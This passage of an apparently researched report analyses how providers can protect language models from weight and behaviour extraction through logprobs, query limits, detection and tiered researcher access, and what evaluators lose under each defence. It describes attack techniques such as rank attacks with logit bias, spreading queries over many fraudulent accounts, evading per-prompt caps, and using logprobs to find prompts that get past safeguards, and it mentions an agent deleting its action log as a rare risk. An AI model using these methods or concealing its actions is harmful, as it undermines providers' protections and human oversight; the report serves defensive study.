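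A known attack recovers the last layer alone with fairly close to the minimum number of queries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the layer has about 410 million weights, or 6.6 billion bits at 16 bits each. A query that returns five logprobs gives 80 bits, so an attacker needs at least 82 million queries. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack would take under 400 million for gpt-3.5-turbo, less than five times that minimum.

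A limit should therefore count both an account's queries and the bits it receives. The largest answer in the table contains about eight million times as much information as the smallest, but a query limit counts each as one query. A daily budget of 3.2 million bits would allow 10,000 answers with 20 logprobs each, or 24 activation vectors. This would hardly affect someone who reads text, but it would stop most research on activations.

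### How attackers got thousands of accounts

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported that outsiders had collected their models' answers to train other models. These campaigns show how a determined company gets around a limit on each account, but they aimed to copy the models' behavior and are not evidence that anyone recovered weights.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole period. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven companies. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

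Anthropic gives enough detail about four of these campaigns to estimate how active each account was. The last column shows the average number of exchanges per account per day.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | peak day | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
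| Moonshot AI | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

The averages are rough, since some accounts must have been busier than others and Anthropic may have banned some partway through, but none is close to 10,000 a day. To stop Moonshot's campaign with a limit alone, Anthropic would have had to allow each account fewer than six exchanges a day, which would make the service useless to most customers. At Alibaba's peak rate, an attacker could send the 4.2 million queries of an efficient rank attack in a day and a half, though an exchange with Claude reveals much less about the weights than one of those queries does.

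The companies mostly bought access through proxy services known as transfer stations. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Banning accounts had only a temporary effect. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

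NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) warns that attackers also spread their queries over several companies that sell access to the same model. When one route is blocked, the attackers' software automatically switches to another. A limit that each cloud provider enforces separately would therefore give an attacker several allowances. OpenAI described a similar problem in a memo to a US House committee. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the memo suggests that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and that the copying continued despite OpenAI's efforts to stop it.

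Some of the copying required no extra queries. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to record what its customers asked and received. Query limits cannot prevent an account's owner, or a service in between, from selling the answers. But transcripts of ordinary conversations would be of little use for the rank attack, because they don't include scores for thousands of tokens on the same prompt.

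A smaller campaign might not need many accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. A single account sending 10,000 prompts a day could send 100,000 in ten days. Google recognized the attack from the prompts while it was happening, but does not say how many accounts were involved.

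Outsiders can't check these figures, which come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. The agencies' advisory supports the general picture but is unreliable on details. For example, it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the exact totals matter little here, because the attackers would still have had hundreds of accounts even if Anthropic had overstated the number tenfold.

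### A cap on biased queries per prompt

A provider could limit how often anyone may query the same prompt, instead of limiting each account. Carlini and colleagues proposed this for interfaces that let a logit bias affect the returned logprobs. If each query reveals at most five logits, a cap of *T* biased queries per prompt limits the attacker to 5*T* logits on that prompt.

Capping the number of queries an account can make on each prompt would be an unusually strong defense because the rank attack has a sharp threshold. An attacker who sees no more than *h* logits on each prompt learns practically nothing about the last layer, as with a fixed top 20. If *h* is 4,096, a cap of 800 queries at five logits each leaves the attacker with at most 4,000 logits per prompt. Collecting them on a million prompts doesn't help, whereas an attacker can overcome noise and ordinary rate limits by sending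 more queries.

Carlini and colleagues point out three problems with capping biased queries. One is that if the provider sets the cap just below *h*/5, where *h* is the model's hidden dimension, an attacker can learn *h* from the cap. If an interface refuses the 820th biased query on every prompt, *h* is probably about 4,096. The provider therefore has to choose the cap without regard to *h*, for example by allowing 200 queries on every model it sells, which would protect any model with a hidden dimension above 1,000.

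The provider also has to count how often each prompt comes up. An interface that handles every request independently is simpler to run and can spread requests over many machines. To keep these counts, the machines would have to share a total for every prompt that anyone had sent with a bias.

Query limits have to count queries across all accounts. The efficient rank attack sends each of its 4,100 prompts about a thousand times, with different biases. An attacker with a thousand accounts can send each prompt once from each account, and no account exceeds any reasonable cap.

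Carlini and colleagues warn that a shared count creates a privacy risk. Suppose a user sends a prompt for the first time and the interface refuses after 150 biased queries instead of 200. The user then knows that someone else has sent exactly the same text. An attacker could use this to check whether a rival company had asked about a particular document.

An attacker might also try to evade the cap by varying the prompt slightly, for example by changing one unimportant word near the beginning of a long text. The activations would differ, so the attacker couldn't combine the logits exactly. But a small enough difference would act like a little noise, which the rank attack tolerates. Nobody seems to have tested this. Counting similar prompts together would prevent this evasion, but would make the shared count more complicated and more likely to affect innocent users.

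Few researchers would notice a cap of 200 queries, since that is enough to cover up to 1,000 chosen tokens on a prompt. But the cap would interfere with the audits for unannounced updates that Finlayson and colleagues described, which need every token's logit.

### Detecting an attack from its queries

Providers can also try to recognize attackers by what they ask. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) proposed an early method of this kind in *PRADA: Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks*. It was designed for image classifiers and works on each account separately:

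1. For each new image, find the most similar earlier image in the same class and measure the distance between the two.
2. Collect these distances as the account sends more images.
3. Test whether the distances follow a bell curve, as they roughly do for natural images.
4. Flag the account if they deviate too far from one.

Attacks at the time queried many slightly altered versions of a few images, so the distances between their queries clustered around particular values. PRADA detected every attack its designers tried and flagged none of their simulated ordinary users.

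An attacker who knows the test can send different images. Knockoff Nets uses ordinary photographs, and the distances between them need not bunch together. The attacker can also divide the queries among accounts so that none sends enough for a reliable test. In Moonshot's campaign, the average account sent about 56 requests in ten days.

Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) tested their detector, SEAT, against attackers who knew about it. SEAT trains a network to recognize similar queries and cancels an account that sends too many of them. The attacker then has to open another account or work harder to make the queries look different, which raised the cost of an attack by a factor of 3.8 to 16 in their tests. That increase is useful, but a company could still easily afford the attack, since even 16 times the price of finding gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's dimension is only $3,200.

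Attacks on language models use queries that look even more ordinary. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, four of the six copying methods draw their queries from a shared collection that includes a million real chatbot conversations. Liu and colleagues test PRADA, SEAT and a third detector by comparing batches of attack queries with batches of ordinary ones. Detection is harder for a provider when a proxy service mixes both kinds in the same account.

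Patterns across accounts are more revealing. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. It also looks for variations of one prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. To find such patterns, a provider has to analyze many customers' requests together. Anthropic's September report describes the contents of some relayed requests, such as surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu, so its investigators could evidently read them.

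Researchers' accounts can look much like attackers'. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several signs of an attack from the agencies' advisory, including use around the clock without idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit. An automated evaluation often runs day and night and uses its whole allowance at once. According to Anthropic, one company tested over 12,000 ways of making Claude reveal its reasoning. An outside team might do the same to check how well Claude protects it.

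Even a small error rate would affect many innocent users. If a provider has ten million accounts and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it flags 10,000 legitimate accounts, twice as many as in the largest pool of accounts Anthropic found Alibaba using.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected attackers receive, and Help Net Security reports that providers can switch such accounts to a weaker model without telling the account holders. A researcher flagged by mistake would notice a ban, but might not notice these changes and could publish results about a model that ordinary customers never use.

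### A theoretical limit on detection

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved that some attacks are undetectable by any practical method that looks only at queries. He considers defenses with two properties:

- **Completeness:** ordinary users can query the model freely.
- **Soundness:** the defense catches anyone whose queries would let them copy the model.

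The theorem applies to models simple enough to write as a decision tree of moderate size, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. No efficient defense of this kind can have both properties for these models if a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe.

That problem is called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a list of bits. You receive many random lists and, for each one, are told whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some of these answers are wrong. You could find the secret positions by solving linear equations if every answer were correct, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors.

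Karchmer's attacker uses this difficulty to disguise queries, much as encryption disguises a message. To anyone without the attacker's secret, the queries look like random examples of the kind an ordinary user would send. The attacker can use the secret to combine the answers and learn what a set of carefully chosen queries would have revealed. A defense that flagged these queries without also flagging ordinary users would provide a way to solve the cryptographic problem.

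Detection may still be useful for language models. They differ from small decision trees, and no one has shown how to disguise the rank attack in this way. That attack needs many biased queries on the same prompt, which few ordinary users send.

The theorem is more relevant to functional copying, where attackers have found a simpler way to disguise their queries. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. The requests looked ordinary because ordinary customers had written them. Anthropic detected the campaigns partly from account and network information, which the theorem does not cover.

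Karchmer's result also does not rule out other defenses. A provider can change the answers, check who its users are, or charge for each query. It can also cap the number of queries per account, which will work if ordinary users need fewer queries than an attacker and the attacker can't open more accounts.

### Making answers more expensive

A provider could let everyone continue but demand more from those who have learned the most. Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this with computing time in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. Before users can read an answer, their computer has to solve a puzzle:

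1. The provider estimates how much information the account's queries have revealed.
2. It sends the user a random text and a difficulty *N*, which increases with that estimate.
3. The user's computer tries different numbers until adding one to the text produces a hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint, that starts with *N* zero bits.
4. The provider checks the solution with a single calculation and releases the answer.

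The computer has to try about 2^N numbers on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. With N = 20, it needs about a million attempts, and with N = 27 about 130 million. In tests on image classifiers, the method slowed attacks by a factor of up to 100 and ordinary use by a factor of at most two. It delays researchers but doesn't reduce their precision, because users receive exact answers.

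The researchers use a method from privacy research to estimate how much information an answer reveals. The provider trains many models on separate parts of the training data and compares their predictions. An answer reveals little about any particular part of the data if the models all agree, and more if they disagree. Attackers often send unusual images, on which the models disagree.

This measure would be a poor fit for the rank attack because it concerns what an answer reveals about the training data, while the rank attack works with any prompts whose activations point in enough different directions. Training dozens of large language models to estimate the leakage would also be very expensive. A provider could instead raise the difficulty as the number of bits returned or the number of logits read on each prompt increases.

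An attacker can weaken a defense that requires more work for each successive query from an account by splitting the queries among many accounts. Suppose each account's first query takes one unit of work, its second takes two, and so on. One account that sends a million queries has to do about 500 billion units of work, while a thousand accounts that send a thousand queries each do only about 500 million in total. Under a flat price per query, splitting the queries would save nothing.

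Computational puzzles would also hinder a rival company that trains its own language models less than a university group, because the company has far more computers. The provider could give approved researchers easier puzzles, but then it would have to check their identities.

### Open accounts and identified researchers

The number of answers that researchers need varies widely, and the larger studies need as many as an attack. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested models' safeguards by trying up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests, for a total of up to 1.59 million answers per model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. The table compares these studies with some smaller ones.

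| Study | What it needs | Time at 10,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model once on MMLU | about 14,000 short answers | 1.4 days |
| Train a probe on 10,000 statements | 10,000 activation vectors | 1 day |
| Check for model changes every hour for a year | 87,600 sets of logprobs | no delay, at 240 a day |
| Show that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 answers | 300,000 answers without a failure | 30 days |
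| Try 10,000 variations of 159 harmful requests | up to 1.59 million answers | 159 days |
| Train a sparse autoencoder on 40 billion tokens | 40 billion activation vectors | 4,000 days, at 1,000 tokens per query |

The fourth row assumes the researcher wants 95 percent confidence. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failure in 300,000 answers would be about 5 percent.

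A limit of 10,000 queries a day would barely affect the first three studies but would delay the next two by months. Those two can use text alone, which doesn't help the rank attack, so a provider could allow them many more queries but return no scores. If GPT-4's vectors are as long as those in the example, the sparse autoencoder needs about 650 times as many vectors as the counting floor for a trillion-weight model. Any limit that allowed that study would also let an attacker exceed the floor. The provider would have to train the autoencoder on its own computers, as OpenAI did, or trust whoever received the vectors.

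A provider can establish trust more easily with a few known people than with the public. Suppose it lets 50 research groups combine a logit bias with logprobs and gives each a total of 100,000 such queries. An efficient rank attack on a model with *h* = 4,096 needs 4.2 million of these queries, so 42 groups would have to cooperate secretly. If anyone could get the same allowance with an email address and a payment card, one person could open 42 accounts in an afternoon.

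When only a few researchers have access, the provider can count their queries together without monitoring its other customers. It can require them to sign a contract and ask about an unusual experiment before blocking it. The provider could therefore give them exact scores under a query limit that would offer no protection on open accounts.

But attackers will try to pass as researchers. Anthropic reported in February that its programs for education, security research and startups were among the most common ways to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has since tightened the programs' checks. Attackers also steal API keys, and a key stolen from an approved group would come with that group's larger allowance. In the example, one stolen key would provide only 2.4 percent of the queries the attack needs, so the provider would have time to notice the theft, as long as it didn't renew the allowance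 every day.

Checking identities also gives the provider power over who may study its models. It could refuse a critic, or take months to approve a student from outside a well-known institution. Researchers who want to compare what they receive with what ordinary customers do would still need an open account, with all its limits.

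## What evaluators lose when probabilities are cut or altered

Evaluators use a model's probabilities to score multiple-choice answers, to check whether its confidence matches its accuracy, to look for test questions in its training data, and to notice unannounced updates. A fixed list of the top 20 logprobs is enough for some of this work and reveals almost nothing about the weights. Identifying the kind of update a provider made requires the same full outputs as the rank attack. Many evaluations, especially of agents, need only text. Providers could reserve exact scores for vetted researchers, but a stolen account can do more harm when each answer contains more information.

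### Scoring answers

To grade a multiple-choice test by probability, an evaluator reads the logprobs of the letters A to D at the start of the answer and takes the letter with the highest logprob as the model's choice. This works even if the model would have written a rambling answer. If the options are longer than one token, the evaluator adds up the logprobs of each option's tokens. An option whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 scores −1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36.

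Probabilities also make a test more precise. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. With one written answer per question, the total score has a standard error of 1.6 points. Reading the probabilities removes the randomness of sampling each answer and lowers the error to 0.9 points, which would otherwise take about 3,000 questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests logprobs as partial compensation for evaluators who get little time with a model.

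A change to OpenAI's interface in March 2024 broke one way of scoring multiple-choice answers. A developer had been asking a GPT model questions with options A to E and adding a bias of 100 to each letter, so that the five returned logprobs always belonged to the five options. After the change, the list for one question instead contained B, "The", "Option" and two variants of B with an extra space or quotation mark. B had a probability of 99.995 percent, and the developer could tell only that each of the other letters had a probability below about one in 40 million. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, another developer asked for a way around the same problem.

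The missing logprobs hardly matter for grading that multiple-choice question, but they would matter to someone studying which wrong answers the model gives the most probability. When a model is unsure, the 20 most likely tokens should usually include every answer letter, so OpenAI's increase from 5 logprobs to 20 probably fixed most of the problem for short answers. It didn't help with longer options, because the interface scores only the tokens the model writes, not ones the evaluator supplies.

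### What noise does to confidence

A model is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a 70 percent probability are right. Evaluators test this by grouping answers with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with its share of correct answers.

Suppose a question has two possible answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The gap between their logits is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If the provider adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The answers change places when the noise lowers the gap by more than 2.2, which has a probability of

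Φ(−2.2 / 1.41) ≈ 0.06

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the same noise reached only a quarter of the tokens, as in the milder settings that Boyle and colleagues tested, the order would reverse about 1 percent of the time.

Now suppose a test consists of many such questions and the model is perfectly calibrated, so its preferred answer is right 90 percent of the time. Without noise, every answer would fall in one group, with a confidence of 90 percent and an accuracy of 90 percent. With noise on every token, an evaluator who relies on the returned scores would get these results:

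| Returned confidence | Share of questions | Average confidence | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70% | 15% | 61% | 67% |
| 70 to 95% | 55% | 86% | 88% |
| Over 95% | 30% | 97% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 85% | 85% |

The model now looks overconfident when it is most certain and underconfident when it is least certain. Confidence and accuracy differ by about 4 points on average across the groups, and testing more questions would not reduce this gap. An evaluator who checked only the totals in the bottom row would miss the problem.

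With the noise added, the average logit gap over 10,000 questions would still be 2.2, give or take 0.014. But the average probability of the model's preferred answer would fall from 0.90 to 0.84, because probabilities can't rise above 1. Adding 1 to the gap raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.96, while subtracting 1 lowers it to 0.77. An evaluator who knows the size of the noise can correct for this, and a provider could publish that size without revealing the secret key. Evaluators could not correct calibration this way under the softplus defense, because it moved half of the probability to other tokens using a factor that users don't know.

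If the noise is drawn anew for each query, averaging 100 answers to each question reduces the noise in the gap to 0.14 and practically eliminates reversals. Averaging doesn't help with repeatable noise, because an order that is reversed once is reversed all 100 times. Rewording the question would draw new noise, but it might also change the model's real answer.

### Looking for memorized test questions

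A high score means little if the model was trained on the test. If a test's questions are in an arbitrary order, a model that wasn't trained on the published file should not favor that order over others. An evaluator can check this by adding up the logprobs of the whole file in the published order and in 99 random ones. The published order would get the highest total by chance only 1 time in 100.

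This method tolerates noise fairly well. With 10,000 tokens and noise of 1 on each logprob, the total would be off by about 100. If memorization raises the average logprob by 0.05 per token, the total rises by 500, which is still easy to detect. The noise affects all the orders alike, so it can hide memorization but should not produce more false alarms.

Some tests for memorized questions need the model's probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, which OpenAI stopped returning in 2023. Evaluators can still give a model the first half of a question and check whether it writes the second half, but this catches only nearly word-for-word memorization.

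Information about the training data would be better evidence than either test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, say that access to the data can help auditors avoid problems such as contamination. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, mention a more limited option, in which researchers can check whether a given text is in the dataset using a fixed number of queries. These queries would reveal nothing about the last layer, but researchers would have to trust the provider's search.

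### Detecting updates and substitutions

Finlayson and colleagues call the space that contains all of a model's logit vectors the model's image. The image depends only on the last layer, so an auditor can infer what kind of update the provider made by checking whether the outputs, the image or both have changed.

| Outputs for the same prompt | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
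| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Different | Changed in only a few directions | A LoRA update |
| Different | Changed | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. Finlayson and colleagues left the algorithm for recognizing LoRA updates to future work, so the third row describes a proposal.

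In the four-token vocabulary from the first section, for example, the logprobs of *maybe* and *stop* add up to twice the logprob of *yes* for every prompt because of W, and the same is true of their logits. For the first prompt, the logprobs −0.49 and −2.49 add up to −2.98, which is twice −1.49. Suppose the provider adds a hidden instruction that changes the logits for that prompt from 2, 1, 3 and 1 to 1, 3, 4 and −2. The probabilities are very different, but 4 and −2 still add up to twice 1, so the auditor can tell that the last layer probably hasn't changed. If the provider had instead retrained the last layer, and this had raised the original logit of *maybe* from 3 to 3.2, the sum would have been 4.2 instead of 4.

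Finlayson and colleagues tried this on saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model. An output from training step 120,000 fitted the image of that version but not the images of the versions saved just before and after it. An auditor could use the same test to detect a company secretly selling an open model whose license forbids it, even if the company has added a hidden prompt. A company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a failed match doesn't prove that the model is original.

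Rounding logprobs to one decimal would hide the change in the toy example, because rounding alone can shift the sum by 0.2. Adding noise of 1 to every logprob would shift it by about 2.4. An evaluator who sees only the top 20 logprobs from a real model has no such rule to check.

Auditors need less probability data if they only want to know whether a model has changed. The test by Chauvin and colleagues, which compares average logprobs for a one-letter prompt, works with truncated outputs. When an interface returns no logprobs, as with OpenAI's most capable models, auditors have to sample answers and count them instead. To detect that an answer's probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.88, they would need about 2,000 answers from before the change and 2,000 from after it.

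### What researchers ask for

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of the researchers, all at universities, said the access they could get had influenced which projects they pursued. They recommend a special research interface that would show logits, let researchers choose how the model samples tokens, allow fine-tuning, and keep old versions available. Bucknall and Trager note that robustness papers used output probabilities particularly often, though their sample included only seven such papers. Calculating perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, also requires output probabilities.

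Only six of the 66 papers relied entirely on a commercial interface. This is weak evidence that few researchers need more from these interfaces, because those who can't get suitable outputs either study open models or drop the project. The papers also date from April 2023 or earlier, before tests of agents became common.

Casper and colleagues go further and argue that queries and outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. But they mostly ask for access to weights, gradients, fine-tuning and internal documents. Of the 15 techniques in their summary table, four require only queries, and adding output probabilities makes just one more possible. In that technique, the auditor repeatedly changes a prompt and keeps the changes that make a harmful answer more likely.

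Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts, and a small change to the prompt raises this to three in 10,000. An evaluator who sees only text would need about 40,000 answers to each version to be reasonably confident of the difference. With logprobs, two queries are enough if "Sure" is among the top 20 tokens. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would make both zero, but rounding the logprobs to one decimal would preserve the difference, since they are −9.2 and −8.1. Criminals can use the same technique to get around a model's safeguards, so providers have a reason to restrict logprobs apart from protecting the weights.

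In newer proposals, probabilities are one of several things that evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for outside evaluators and place logprobs in the second. They read the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as treating the first level, which does not include logprobs, as the minimum and the second as the state of the art. They emphasize time at least as much as logprobs. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

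Charnock and colleagues warn that logprobs can reveal a model's hidden dimension, but conclude that the middle level of access is unlikely to pose significant security risks. That is reasonable if evaluators receive a fixed top 20 logprobs, but the middle level also lets them change the sampling algorithm. If this included a logit bias that affected the returned logprobs, the rank attack would work again.

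*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also puts logits in the middle level. The Google-supported report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff. It links access to outputs and logits with functional copying and attempts to reconstruct how a company built its model. It does not distinguish the risk of returning text from the risk of returning logits, although a copier can do a great deal with text alone.

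### Evaluations that need only text

Bucknall and Trager also found that basic access to a model's answers was enough for many evaluations, because most of them measure what a model does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this access should be the minimum for any audit. Such access works for any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice.

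The argument is strongest for agents. An evaluator who asks an agent to repair a program cares whether the program works at the end. The agent could succeed through many different sequences, each thousands of tokens long, so the evaluator can infer almost nothing about the overall chance of success from the probability of any one sequence. The evaluator has to run the task repeatedly and count the successes.

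Logprobs are also less informative when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose its reasoning leads to answer A in 70 percent of attempts and to B in the rest, and it then always assigns 99 percent probability to the answer it reached. An evaluator who reads the final logprobs once will see 99 percent for A or 99 percent for B. To learn that the model chooses A about 70 percent of the time, the evaluator must sample the reasoning many times, and could then count the answers without logprobs. Evaluators therefore lose less when logprobs are removed from reasoning models than they would have lost from the same change in 2023.

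Probabilities would still help evaluators detect rare decisions. Suppose that at a certain point in a task, an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a log of its actions. An evaluator would have to replay that moment about 30,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing the deletion. If the model acts without further reasoning and the first token identifies the action, one query with logprobs could reveal the risk. Some of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees expected behavioral tests to become less adequate as models grew more capable.

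Text-only evaluation also costs more, because evaluators must collect many samples in place of one precise number. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that statistically significant results could get expensive without free credits. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programs that give academics access to AI models or computing power, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and the University of Toronto's Claude API Credit Award. Credits pay for more queries, but they don't by themselves make an interface return more information per query.

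### Exact scores for vetted researchers

Bucknall and Trager propose giving more trusted researchers more sensitive access than a larger group gets. A provider could return exact scores to the trusted researchers and degraded ones to the public. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how different levels of access affect the risk of model theft. For output scores, the published attacks suggest a rough answer. The table assumes a hidden dimension of 4,096 and no noise. Only the fourth row allows a logit bias.

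| What a query returns | Evaluations it allows | Queries needed to find the hidden dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Agent tasks, written tests | No known practical method |
| A fixed top 20 logprobs | Short multiple-choice tests, calibration, alarms for updates | No known practical method |
| The logprob of one token the user supplies | Long answer options, memorization tests | About 17 million |
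| The logprobs of four tokens the user chooses | Comparisons of chosen answers | About 4.2 million |
| All logprobs | Identifying the type of update | About 4,100 |

The third row assumes that an attacker sends each of 4,100 texts 4,100 times, with a different final token each time. A single query could return a score for every token of a long text, but it would add only one new score for the position the attacker is studying.

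A provider therefore doesn't need to restrict the top 20 logprobs to vetted researchers to protect the weights. Doing so might still hinder functional copying or automated searches for harmful prompts, but degrading the logprobs would exclude many people from fairly ordinary research. Separate tiers protect more in the last three rows, where the public could otherwise combine many accounts to recover the last layer.

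Any query limit that allows the audit in the last row also allows the rank attack, so vetting auditors can't make it safe. The provider has to either accept that every such auditor could work out the last layer, or have the auditor run the test on the provider's computers and take away only the result.

A stolen research account is more dangerous when each query returns more. In the earlier example of 50 groups with 100,000 queries each, if each account has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 40 percent. If the queries return four chosen logprobs, the thief gets only a small fraction of what the attack needs. If they return all logprobs, the thief needs about 4 percent of the allowance and could finish within hours. The provider would then have little time to notice, and revoking the account afterwards would not get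 the weights back.

Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose as risks at every level. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and had used the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data. Forgotten accounts add to the risk just as active ones do. If the provider in the example never closed the accounts of 50 earlier groups, the yearly chance of at least one theft would rise from 40 to 63 percent. Accounts that expire automatically would prevent this increase with almost no harm to research.

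Hurel and colleagues also cite Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which soon appeared in full on a public file-sharing network. That case shows vetting can fail, but the researchers had received the weights themselves, whereas a thief with access to full logprobs would get only the last layer.

### Who gets in

In any tiered system, someone has to decide who counts as a researcher. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that the criteria raise difficult questions of fairness. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how such programs can avoid entrenching inequalities between institutions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that universities, governments or civil society organizations choose the researchers, so that companies can't favor friendly ones. It also proposes that suspended researchers be able to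 appeal. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) likewise recommends that policymakers set up an independently run program. Independent selection would reduce favoritism, but it would not make researchers' accounts harder to steal.

People outside the program would also have trouble checking its results. Suppose a vetted team reports that a model is perfectly calibrated, and a student repeats the test on a public interface with noise of 1 on each logit. The student would find a false error of 4 points, as in the earlier example, and might conclude that the team was wrong. Publishing the size of the noise would let the student correct for it, at least roughly.

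The provider could also run a test itself and release only the summary. Bucknall and Trager describe an OpenMined proposal in which auditors write their code using mock data and the provider runs it on the real system. For a calibration test with 10,000 questions, the provider could return the exact average confidence and accuracy for each of ten groups of questions. These 20 numbers would be far too few for a rank attack, and anyone could receive them.

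The provider would need safeguards, because an attacker could submit a test, resubmit it without one question, and calculate that question's probability from the difference between the two averages. Rounding the averages to a tenth of a point would hide a single probability among 1,000 or more, and an evaluator would hardly notice the rounding. The evaluator would still have to trust that the provider ran the test honestly, but could check the reported accuracy against a few hundred ordinary text answers.
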